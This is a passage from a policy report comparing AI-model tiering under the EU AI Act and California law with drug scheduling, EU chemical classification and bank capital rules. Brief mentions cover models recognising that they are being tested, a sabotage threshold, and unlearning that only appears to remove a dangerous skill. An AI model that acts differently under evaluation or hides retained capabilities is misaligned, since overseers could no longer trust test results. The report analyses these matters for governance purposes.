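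A right to petition would also help, because the EU AI Act gives outside researchers who discover a dangerous capability no formal right to demand that the Commission designate the model. NORML's first petition shows that such a right does little without a deadline for the reply.

Temporary scheduling suits AI well, because evaluators often suspect a capability before they can prove it. A regulator could issue a temporary order placing a model in the high-capability tier for a few months while testing continued, much as OpenAI did voluntarily with Astra. The order should lapse unless the regulator produces evidence, because it could otherwise become permanent by default, as the temporary order on fentanyl-related substances nearly did.

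An analogue rule could cover models that developers make by fine-tuning a model already in the tier or by training a smaller model on its answers. Shared parameters or training data would replace chemical structure, and test results would replace the drug's effect. However, developers would need to know the standard before release and should not have to learn it from a jury's verdict.

The comparison is weaker because AI models change quickly. A molecule stays the same, so evidence about LSD from the 1970s still applies today. A developer can update a model within weeks, and an evaluation as slow as the one for xylazine would describe a model that had long since been replaced. A drug's harm also depends on how people use it. For this reason, the *Lancet* group scored crack at 54 and powder cocaine at 27, although they share an active ingredient. Tools and instructions can similarly change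 what a model can do, so regulators would have to classify a model together with those that users are likely to give it.

Evidence is also harder to get for AI models than for drugs. Police can seize a street drug, any licensed laboratory can analyse it, and hospitals record the harm it does. Only the developer can grant full access to a closed AI model, and regulators cannot wait for years of harm before they classify it. New medicines are a closer parallel, because the manufacturer runs most of the studies and proposes a schedule. But the FDA can insist on seeing those studies, since the company needs its approval to sell the drug. Neither the EU nor California requires approval before a developer releases a model, so their regulators have less leverage to get the same evidence in time.

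## What happens when chemical companies classify their own products?

Chemical companies, unlike drug companies, classify most of their own products, using criteria that governments have agreed and published. In the EU, public authorities set the classification for the most serious hazards, such as cancer, and every supplier must use it. The AI Act divides classification between companies and authorities in a broadly similar way. But chemical suppliers have been reporting their classifications to a public database for more than a decade, so it is possible to see how often they disagree.

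### Criteria that suppliers can apply themselves

The United Nations publishes the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS), which defines types of hazard and the evidence needed to place a chemical in each. An expert subcommittee maintains it on a two-year cycle (United Nations, 2024). The system is not binding. Each country can choose which hazard classes to adopt, according to Trace One's *The eleventh revision of GHS has been published*.

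The EU applies the GHS through Regulation 1272/2008 on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP). *Fulfilling the criteria for CLP classification* (Kättström, Beronius and colleagues, 2024) lists the regulation's criteria for 17 physical hazards (such as explosiveness), 11 health hazards, four environmental hazards and one hazard to the ozone layer. The EU has also added classes that the GHS did not yet include, such as one for chemicals that disrupt hormones.

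Some criteria are purely numerical. Toxicologists measure the short-term danger of swallowing a chemical by its LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A chemical with an LD50 of 5 or less is in category 1, the most dangerous. The upper limits for categories 2, 3 and 4 are 50, 300 and 2,000. A supplier can work out the class of a mixture from its ingredients:

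100 / LD50 of the mixture = sum of (percentage of each ingredient / its LD50)

Suppose that 10 per cent of a cleaning product is a chemical with an LD50 of 100, and that nothing else in it is toxic:

100 / LD50 = 10 / 100, so LD50 = 1,000

The pure chemical is in category 3 and the cleaning product is in category 4. Two suppliers who agree on the recipe and the LD50 must reach the same classification.

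Classifying carcinogens takes more judgement. Category 1A is for known human carcinogens, 1B for presumed ones and 2 for suspected ones. Suppliers have to weigh all the available studies, and experts may weigh them differently.

CLP mainly governs labels and packaging. It does not ban any chemicals or require anyone to test them. Kättström and colleagues found 20 other laws that attach further duties to its classes. A chemical that causes cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm triggers duties under 19 of them, and seven prohibit certain uses or exposures, such as its use in toys. Most of these duties apply whether the supplier or the EU chose the class, but a few, such as the ban on carcinogens in cosmetics, cover only chemicals that the EU itself has classified.

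CLP also requires stronger evidence for leniency than for caution. Under its latest revision, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2865* (2024), a supplier must set a stricter concentration limit for an ingredient if "adequate and reliable" evidence shows a hazard below the standard limit. It can set a looser one only in exceptional circumstances and with evidence that is also conclusive. Anthropic's 2025 policy followed the same principle by requiring the company to show that a model was far enough below a threshold.

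### How the EU fixes a class for everyone

A harmonised classification replaces the supplier's own judgement for the hazards it covers. The EU normally uses it for cancer, mutations, reproductive harm and respiratory allergies, and the 2024 revision added hormone disruption and several kinds of long-lasting pollution. Active ingredients in pesticides need a harmonised classification for every hazard.

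Article 37 of CLP allows a national authority to propose a class for a chemical or a group of similar chemicals. The Commission can also ask the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) or the European Food Safety Authority to prepare a proposal. A manufacturer, importer or business user may submit one only if the chemical has no harmonised entry for that hazard. Under the revised rules, authorities and companies must announce their intention before submitting a proposal, and ECHA publishes the chemical's name within a week.

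ECHA then checks that the dossier meets the legal requirements, and returns it if it does not. Companies and other interested parties can comment. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment, made up of scientists nominated by the member states, must adopt an opinion within 18 months under *Article 37*, published on REACH Online. ECHA explains that this period starts only when the dossier complies with the rules, so a weak proposal can take much longer.

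If the Commission decides that a harmonised class is appropriate, it adds the chemical to a binding list in Annex VI, preferably by the end of the calendar year after the committee publishes its opinion. Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and either can extend this by two more. Suppliers usually get 18 months to change their labels.

A company that later finds evidence that may change a chemical's harmonised class must submit it, whether the chemical now looks safer or more dangerous. The evidence must go to an authority in a country where the chemical is on sale, not directly to ECHA, and that authority can accept or refuse the proposed change. This stops companies from repeatedly reopening decisions they dislike, but it also lets a national official block a good case.

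Few chemicals go through this procedure. Kättström and colleagues report that the EU adopted harmonised classifications for 48 substances in 2020, and that each took six to seven years. By the end of 2021, the EU had harmonised about 4,500 of the 206,000 substances in ECHA's inventory. Under the 2024 revision, authorities should propose groups of chemicals where possible, but they must show that evidence on some members reliably predicts the properties of the others. US officials did not have to meet that standard before they placed a whole family of fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I.

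### What suppliers report

Suppliers must tell the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) how they classify each hazardous substance they sell, and ECHA publishes the classifications in an inventory. It does not verify these notifications, although it can review the fuller data that companies file under REACH, the EU's main law on registering chemicals. The inventory had only unverified notifications for 89 per cent of the substances.

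The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) gives several measures of how far suppliers agreed in late 2021:

| What ECHA counted | In agreement | In disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Substances | 78% | 22% |
| Notifications, counting a group of companies once | 31% | 69% |
| Notifications, counting every company in a group | 77% | 23% |

The 78 per cent figure makes suppliers look more consistent than they are. There were about 751,000 notifications in total, so the substances with a single classification had an average of 1.4 each:

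(0.31 × 751,000) / (0.78 × 206,000) ≈ 1.4

With an average that low, more than half of these substances must have had only one notification, with no other to compare it with. The substances with several classifications had more than 11 notifications each. Suppliers therefore disagreed most often where several had classified the same chemical.

Many of the matching results behind the 77 per cent figure may be copies rather than independent findings. Groups of companies, averaging 44 members, each file a single classification for all their members, and ECHA's software suggests existing classifications to newcomers.

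Companies can have good reasons to classify the same substance differently. One firm's version may contain a hazardous impurity, or come as a fine powder when another firm sells a liquid, and studies of the substance may conflict. The consultancy Amec Foster Wheeler found in 2017 that 59 per cent of companies using the inventory had seen more than one classification for the same substance. The main reason was disagreement between companies (28 per cent), followed by impurities.

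Missing data is a more troubling cause. CLP does not require tests, so one company may have a cancer study while another has no evidence and leaves that hazard class blank. A company that leaves a class blank has to tell ECHA whether the data were missing, inconclusive or enough to show that the chemical did not meet the criteria. The public inventory did not include this explanation, so readers could not tell whether a blank meant that a chemical had passed a cancer test or had never been tested.

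Inspections that ECHA coordinated found the wrong class on 17 per cent of mixtures, but *Is industry really classifying and labelling hazardous mixtures incorrectly* points out that inspectors did not record whether the class was too mild or too severe. For 9 per cent of the substances they checked, suppliers had not applied the harmonised classification. This error is harder to excuse, because suppliers only had to look the classification up, but it could reflect carelessness as easily as dishonesty. These figures don't show how often companies choose a milder class on purpose, and there is better evidence on deliberate under-reporting in banking.

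ECHA (2013) expected suppliers' classifications to converge on one or a few per substance. The law required suppliers to "make every effort" to agree, but they did not have to reach agreement, and the inventory did not reveal their names. ECHA gave them an online platform for discussion, and in 2015 it invited 3,985 companies that had notified 97 substances to use it. Fewer than 5 per cent did. The number of classifications did not fall, and ECHA closed the platform. It found the disagreements more useful for helping to decide which substances most needed a harmonised class.

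### Explaining a disagreement

The 2024 revision puts more pressure on suppliers. A company must give ECHA a reason if it chooses a milder class than the most severe one in the inventory, or if it introduces a more severe class. Suppliers must notify ECHA within six months of deciding to change a classification. ECHA must publish suppliers' names unless they can justify secrecy on commercial grounds, and must ask them to replace entries it considers incomplete, incorrect or obsolete.

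The environmental group EEB (2021) had wanted to go further and make the most hazardous self-classification automatically binding on every supplier. That would settle disputes quickly and remove any advantage from choosing a milder class, but one company's mistake or one contaminated sample would bind all the others. Requiring an explanation is fairer, provided someone reads it. The revision does not require ECHA to rule on these explanations. Its preamble calls for all notified information to be public, but the list of what ECHA must publish omits the explanations.

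The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2439* (2025) has already changed the timetable. In June 2026 the two institutions provisionally agreed to simplify the rules on classifying and labelling chemicals, according to the Council of the EU. But SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) reports that ECHA still cites problems with poor data, late updates to registrations and a growing workload for its scientific committees. That workload limits how many disputes the EU can settle by harmonising classifications.

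### The titanium dioxide case

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, medicines, food and toys. In 2016 the French agency for food, environmental and occupational safety proposed classifying it as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled (category 1B). The European Chemicals Agency's committee concluded the next year that the evidence supported only the "suspected" category. In 2019 the European Commission adopted that weaker classification for powders in which at least 1 per cent of the material consisted of particles 10 micrometres or less across.

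Manufacturers, importers and other companies challenged the decision, and the EU's General Court annulled it in November 2022. The General Court found a "manifest error" in how the Commission had judged the reliability of a scientific study it had used as the basis for the classification, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025).

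In that study, rats had breathed in titanium dioxide dust. If rats inhale more dust than their lungs can clear, any tumours may result from the overload and say little about ordinary exposure. The committee therefore had to estimate how much space the dust took up in the lungs:

volume = mass / density

Fine particles clump together, and the clumps are less dense than single particles because they contain gaps. If the clumps were half as dense, the same mass of dust would fill twice the volume. The committee had used the density of single particles. The General Court concluded that this understated the overload and made the study look more reliable than it was.

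The General Court also objected that titanium dioxide lacks the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer that CLP requires for this classification. The court thought the danger came from large amounts of fine dust accumulating in the lungs, not from the chemical itself.

France and the Commission appealed, arguing among other things that the court had exceeded the limits of judicial review (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*). In February 2025, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended overturning the annulment (Mondaq, *Titanium dioxide the Court of Justice upholds the annulment of TiO₂ classification*).

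On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment for a narrower reason. It agreed that the General Court had gone too far, because choosing the appropriate density required a scientific assessment that judges should not make. But the General Court had been entitled to find that the committee had not considered every factor relevant to the study, and this was enough to annul the classification. The Court of Justice did not rule on the argument about intrinsic properties.

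The campaign group foodwatch, in *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, calls the judgment contradictory and fears it will encourage more challenges from industry. Antoine Bailleux, in a legal commentary, thinks the court's distinctions reveal its reluctance to review properly whether the scientific assessment was manifestly wrong. The distinction makes sense in principle, since a judge can see that experts ignored the clumping without knowing how much it matters. It is harder to apply in practice because a judge also has to decide which factors are relevant, which is partly a scientific question.

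The classification of titanium dioxide and its labelling duties ended at once, as eco-INSTITUT (2025) noted, though the courts did not find that the substance was safe to inhale. Without a harmonised classification, the decision on how to classify it returned to the suppliers, some of whom had brought the case.

### Are AI tests standardised enough?

Regulators can use chemical companies' own evidence partly because much of it comes from standard tests. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes guidelines that specify how to choose doses, how many animals to use and how long a study should last. Since 1981 its members have accepted one another's results if the laboratory followed the guidelines and good laboratory practice. Government inspectors check that laboratories comply with this practice. Regulators in several countries can therefore rely on the same study, even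 if a company paid for it.

Standard tests make it possible to combine public criteria, self-classification and compulsory central classification. Disagreements remain, as the inventory shows, but the tests narrow them to points that an outsider can examine, such as an impurity or the density of a clump of dust. Without standard tests, a regulator cannot tell whether two companies' results differ because of their products or only because of their tests, and has a weak basis for overruling either company.

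Training compute nearly meets this condition, since developers can use a common formula and the Commission's counting rules. Capability evaluations mostly do not meet it, because companies choose their own tests and the AI Act names no benchmark. Even when every model gets the same questions, the test set-up can distort the result, as it did for DeepSeek-R1. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks are closer to a standard test of a dangerous skill, since models from different companies attempt the same attack, but they test only cyberattack skills. Any AI standard would also need frequent revision as models improve, and evaluators would still have to look for signs that a model had recognised that it was being tested.

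A public inventory would reveal less about AI models than it does about chemicals. Many companies sell the same chemical, so their classifications can be compared, but a closed AI model has only one developer. A second classification would have to come from an outside evaluator with enough access to repeat the developer's tests. Regulators could immediately adopt and improve on one feature of the chemical system by requiring developers to state publicly whether a model stayed in a lower tier because it passed a test, because the results were inconclusive, or because nobody tested it.

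Compulsory classification would be easier to defend in court if regulators and developers had agreed on the tests beforehand. If the Commission designated a model because of one hacking evaluation, the developer could argue that the evaluators had ignored a relevant factor, such as the tools they gave the model or the number of attempts they allowed. The dispute over titanium dioxide lasted almost six years from the Commission's decision to the final judgment, and few AI models stay in use that long.

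## How does a classification get changed?

A regulator can reclassify a product by moving it to another tier, as the US Justice Department did with some marijuana in April 2026. It can also move the line between tiers, which reclassifies every product between the old line and the new one. To move a single AI model, someone has to show what that model can do, whereas to raise the EU's compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the European Commission would have to judge what models in that range can generally do. Many of those models would leave the tier without being tested.

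The rules for moving a single product determine who has to do the work and what happens until they finish:

| | US drugs | EU chemicals | EU AI Act | US federal AI framework | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a change | DEA, the health department or anyone who petitions | A national authority or the Commission. A company must go through a national authority if a harmonised class exists | The provider, the Commission, or the scientific panel through an alert | A developer can ask whether its model is covered | The company's staff |
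| Who decides | DEA's administrator | The Commission | The Commission | Federal officials. The NSA director's exact role is unclear | Executives or an internal committee |
| Time limits | None for a permanent change. A temporary order lasts two years, or three if extended | 18 months for the scientific opinion | The provider must notify within two weeks and wait six months to request reassessment. The Commission has no deadline | No public deadline for the decision | The company sets its own |
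| Burden of proof | Whoever proposes the change | Whoever proposes the class | The provider, to leave the tier. The Commission, to designate a model | Not public | The company chooses |
| What applies meanwhile | The existing schedule, unless DEA issues a temporary order | The existing class | The upper tier's duties, for a model already in it | The developer's choice, unless officials use another law | The company's choice |
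| Appeal | Federal appeals court | EU courts | EU courts | None under the order | None outside the company |

In the systems for drugs, chemicals and EU models, the existing class normally stays in force while regulators consider a change, so delay helps whoever prefers that class. Delay kept marijuana in the strictest schedule for decades. For a dangerous AI model below the EU's compute threshold, delay would instead prolong lighter obligations, because the upper tier's duties may not apply until the Commission designates the model. DEA can impose controls in the meantime with a temporary order, but Article 52 gives the Commission no equivalent power.

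### The dispute over 10^25

The EU set its compute threshold in the December 2023 political agreement on the AI Act. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large models, estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The threshold was about half that, so it covered the strongest models of 2023 and few others.

Many more models have crossed the threshold since. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above it, and another 22 that it believes are below but cannot rule out. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the number in late 2026 must be higher. Developers publish too little for a firm count, so Epoch AI often infers training compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It used this method to estimate Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro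 at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so either could be below the threshold.

Some industry lobbyists want the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Most of the models on Epoch AI's list would then fall below it. Of the 25 with a compute figure, only Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3 reach 10^26. Both listed models from Mistral, France's best-known AI company, would fall below the new threshold, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

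In an early request for change, a French government paper called for a new threshold and new criteria by 2 August 2025, when the duties would begin, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). By July, Germany was also pressing for a higher threshold, and both governments wanted to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision, but alongside a way for providers to rebut the classification.

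Article 52 already lets a provider rebut the classification of its own model, so a provider with a large but unremarkable model does not need a higher threshold to leave the tier. Raising the threshold would remove every model between the old and new thresholds, including those whose providers have not argued for removal.

Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. If the tier is for the most advanced models, as the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities implies, the threshold has to keep up with the largest training runs. Heim and Koessler estimated that these grow fourfold a year. Three years of such growth since 2023 would put the threshold at:

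10^25 × 4^3 = 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP

If the tier is for models above a fixed level of danger, the threshold should fall, because better algorithms produce the same ability with less compute. Anthropic's policy uses a threefold gain in efficiency as its example of a normal year. Three such years would put the threshold at:

10^25 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The second figure is less than a thousandth of the first. Both are rough estimates, but they explain why, among people who agree on the facts, some can want to raise the threshold and others to lower it.

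Raising the threshold once would also work only temporarily. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts the number above the present threshold at between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. It also considers a moving threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. That would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which a small office could plan for. But models would also leave the tier simply because a competitor had trained a larger one.

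Other proposals would change more than the number. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, advised the Commission's research centre to review the threshold regularly with the help of expert groups. CFG's *Advanced AI technical state of play* would keep the existing tier and add a third one above it for "severe systemic risks", with its own compute threshold. The strongest models could then face tougher duties while weaker ones kept theirs. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects to the whole approach because a one-dimensional threshold abandons the technological neutrality on which legislators originally built the Act. However, neutral criteria would take more judgement to apply, and providers would find the result harder to predict.

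The Commission has not moved the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports on an internal note from February that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. This order is unwise if the review leads to a higher threshold, since the Commission would then rely on those criteria to find dangerous models below it. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the Commission still had not committed to an update. Uuk's summary of the November meeting of the AI Board, where member states discuss the Act, mentions no change either.

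At the start of December 2026 the threshold is therefore still 10^25 FLOP, although the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission must adjust it when technological developments require it. The Commission can do so through a delegated act, without a new law. Parliament and the Council would normally have three months to object, so a new threshold is unlikely to apply before March 2027.

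### Asking the Commission to look again

A provider whose model the Commission has designated must wait six months before it can ask for a reassessment, and its request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A provider that thinks the Commission misread the original evidence has to go to court instead. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

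The delay stops providers from using up the AI Office's time with repeated requests, but six months is a long time for a leading model. OpenAI went from previewing GPT-5.6 to releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in about five months. A company working at that speed would usually have a newer model on sale before it could ask for the old one to be reassessed. Reassessment is more useful for open-weight models, which people may keep using for years. Even then, the provider has no guarantee of an answer, because under Article 52 the Commission "may decide" to reassess and has no deadline.

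The six-month wait does not apply to a provider that disputes the compute presumption when it notifies the European Commission. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the extra duties end when it tells the provider of its decision. If the Commission rejects them, it treats the duties as having applied since the model met the threshold.

### California's yearly review

California sets a timetable for review but gives its reviewers less power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must report to the legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. SB 53 requires the department to consult academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies. The department must also consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them, how simple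 the definitions are to apply, and whether outsiders could verify the result.

These instructions favour compute and revenue over capability tests, which developers cannot run before training. They do not rule out capability tests, and the department may decide that better coverage is worth some uncertainty. The law also requires the department to consider federal definitions and align with them where this suits the law's purposes. The federal framework is unpublished, so the department cannot yet align with it.

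California will have a public debate about its thresholds every year, which the EU lacks. But California's legislators would have to pass a bill to change the thresholds, while the Commission could act more quickly if it chose to.

### Models that change after release

A model may belong in a different tier a few months after its developer tested it, because the developer may have trained it further, connected it to new tools, or let it use more compute on each answer. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) found that most such techniques improved benchmark results by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. On that estimate, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold, could perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^25.

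Compute thresholds count only some of these changes. Further training by the developer counts in the EU and, as Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out, in California. If a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the provider uses another 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, the total passes 10^25 and the provider must notify the Commission. But new tools and the compute a model uses to answer questions don't add to the total. Compute used for answering also makes it harder for outsiders to estimate a model's training compute. Epoch AI gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, because their benchmark scores no longer indicate how much training they had.

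Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission treats crossing this threshold as a sign that the model's generality, capabilities or risk have changed significantly. It set the threshold high so that most companies could adapt existing models without taking on a provider's duties. A company that exceeds it has to document only its changes and new training data, although a model with systemic risk brings further duties.

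Take again the model with 400 billion parameters that took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. A third of that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so another company would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion further tokens to become a provider. Suppose it used 50 billion tokens of text and code about hacking:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is a hundredth of the amount in the guideline, but it could be enough to make the model much better at cyberattacks. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a modifier that doesn't know how much compute the original model took can use a substitute threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still far more than in the hacking example. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing about the draft guidelines in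 2025, noted that the AI Office knew of no modification in use large enough to count.

The one-third rule protects thousands of small companies from duties they could not carry out, and a much lower threshold would cover a lot of harmless fine-tuning. But it is a poor test of danger, because what a model learns matters more than how long it trains. The Commission calls the figure indicative and says it will still assess cases individually, so it could treat a small but dangerous modification differently. It would be better for the Commission to tell modifiers this in advance, for instance by naming cyberattacks and biological weapons as areas where they cannot rely on the rule.

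### How developers have moved their own lines

A developer can change its own framework without permission. California requires large developers to publish and explain any material change within 30 days, but they do not need the state to approve the explanation.

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added a clause saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company's reason was that its restraint protects the public less when an equally dangerous model is already available. It promised first to confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The clause lets OpenAI change the obligations attached to the High and Critical thresholds without changing the thresholds themselves. This can matter as much as reclassifying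 a model, because weakening the safeguards on a top-tier model has most of the effect of giving it a lower rating.

The revision also removed persuasion from the list of capabilities that OpenAI tracked. OpenAI said it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. Critics replied that these measures begin only after release, whereas the old framework had required a test beforehand. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the company had also stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned versions and had left this off its published list of changes. His objection to the omission is hard to answer, whether or not the change itself was reasonable.

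On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against "sophisticated insiders", including employees with lasting access to the systems that hold its models. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under the narrower standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, drew attention to the timing. The narrower standard may be more realistic, since it is extremely difficult for a company to defend against its own trusted engineers. But outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had reconsidered the threat or had found that it could not meet the original standard in time.

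The policy changed much more in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to pause if it could not make its models safe enough, and version 3 replaced that commitment with regular risk reports and public goals. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training while competitors carried on would help nobody. In the same article, Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on transparency but warned that danger could now build up gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm.

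The new version also raised the threshold for automated research. Under the old policy, a model crossed the first research threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Now it must be able to replace all the company's researchers or help double the pace of progress. Anthropic made the change in the same month that it admitted it could not easily rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the old threshold. A separate threshold for sabotage now covers part of the concern behind the old standard. Ratings from early and late 2026 are still not directly comparable, because they use different criteria.

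Developers learn from experience, and a framework that nobody could revise would soon be useless. But the company that revises the threshold also knows which of its models are about to reach it. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) notes that developers take positions on what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. A simpler safeguard would be for companies to report the next model's results under both the old and new thresholds, so that everyone could see whether the revision had changed its rating.

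### Leaving a tier: GE Capital and MetLife

The United States has tried several ways to let financial companies leave a stricter regulatory tier. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council can designate a nonbank financial company if its distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company under stricter standards. Two-thirds of the council's voting members, including the chair, must agree to a designation, and the council must review each one at least once a year. The AI Act does not require the Commission to review its designations unless a provider asks.

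The council designated GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, in July 2013. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business, partly to get the designation removed. By the time the council released GE Capital in June 2016, the company had cut its assets by more than half and relied much less on short-term borrowing, which can disappear in a panic. It no longer owned an American bank or lent to American consumers. The designation was only one cause of these changes, since General Electric's investors had long wanted a smaller finance business, but the company could see which changes would get it released and made them.

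MetLife, the insurer, left through the courts. The council designated it in December 2014, and MetLife sued the next month. In March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, overturned the decision for two main reasons. The council's own guidance called for an assessment of how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case the council had assumed the distress and considered only the damage that would follow. The expected harm depends on both:

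expected harm = probability of distress × damage if it happens

The judge held that the council could not abandon half of this calculation without explaining why. The council had also refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. The ruling did not establish that MetLife was safe. The government, under a new administration, dropped its appeal in January 2018 before a higher court ruled.

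Prudential, another insurer, was the last of the four designated companies to leave, in October 2018. The council released it after a new analysis, although its total assets had grown since its designation in 2013. In 2019 the council adopted guidance that required it to consider the likelihood of distress and weigh costs against benefits before designating a company. It removed both requirements in 2023. A company's chance of entering or leaving the tier therefore depended partly on who was in office and partly on how it ran its business.

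Only GE Capital's release clearly rewarded a reduction in risk. The EU's rules for AI make it difficult to reward providers in a similar way. A provider cannot reduce the compute that has already gone into a model, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the tier. A designated model has a slightly better chance of leaving, because the criteria for designation include its tools and its number of users, and a provider could restrict either. The Commission has a good reason to disregard safeguards, since users may find a way around them, as researchers did with Claude Fable 5. It could still reward strong safeguards by asking for less frequent reports or fewer repeated tests while keeping the model in the tier.

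The closest equivalent to selling a risky business would be to remove a dangerous skill from the model. Unlearning methods try to do this, but a model may only appear to have lost the knowledge. Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), applied several of these methods and then fine-tuned the models on related facts that an attacker might have. This restored 88 per cent of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. Before a regulator lifts the stricter obligations on a model on these grounds, testers should try to bring the skill back, and the provider should have to show that they failed despite a serious attempt.

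## When does a developer gain from a lower tier, and when from a higher one?

A provider that cannot persuade the European Commission to take its model out of the upper tier might be tempted not to report the model. Whether the provider gains from this depends on how much it saves, how likely the Commission is to find out, and what the Commission can then do. Some developers prefer a higher tier, because a high rating can impress customers and investors and give a company a reason to choose who may use its model.

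### When under-classifying pays

A developer that cares only about money gains from putting a model in too low a tier when:

cost avoided > probability of detection × penalty

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the upper tier would cost a provider €40 million in testing, security and staff. A firm with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million, so it loses by cheating if the chance of detection is above about 13 per cent:

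40 / 300 ≈ 0.13

For a firm with turnover of €100 million, 3 per cent is €3 million, so the €15 million ceiling applies. Even if the Commission were certain to find out, the firm would save €40 million and pay at most €15 million, so no fine within the ceiling would deter it. On these figures, the same is true of any firm with turnover below about €1.3 billion. A young AI company could easily be in this position, since it may spend hundreds of millions of euros of investors' money on training before it sells much.

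A firm that the Commission catches may also have to do the work it skipped. If it then has to spend the full €40 million, the small firm loses by cheating only when the chance of detection exceeds about 73 per cent:

40 / (15 + 40) ≈ 0.73

The Commission can also fine a company for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Losing access to the European market can be a bigger threat than any fine. If the small firm would lose €60 million in profit without its European customers, the total penalty rises to €75 million, and a 53 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. The threat means little to a firm that sells almost nothing in Europe. Damage to reputation is harder to quantify, but it should matter most to developers that sell to banks, hospitals and governments, which need to trust what a supplier tells them about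 security.

The cost of being in the upper tier also varies by developer. Leading developers already run many of the tests, so complying adds less to their costs than to a newcomer's. Delay could cost them more than testing does. If a new model would earn €3 million a day, a month's delay could cost up to €90 million, although some customers would buy later.

Detection is the weak point, because the Commission relies on providers' own compute figures. It can also fine providers only for intentional or negligent infringements, and a provider just below the threshold can claim an honest error. Raising the maximum fine would help deter small firms. The existing maximum already deters large firms if detection is reasonably likely, so for them the Commission would gain more from checking a sample of compute records.

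### Banks that rate their own loans

Banking provides unusually good evidence of what happens when companies measure their own risks. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. The higher the estimate, the more of the loan the bank had to fund with capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it.

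Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, relied on the gradual introduction of the rules. A company might have loans from two large banks, one that had already moved that type of loan to the new system and one that was waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but only the first bank's estimate affected how much capital the bank needed.

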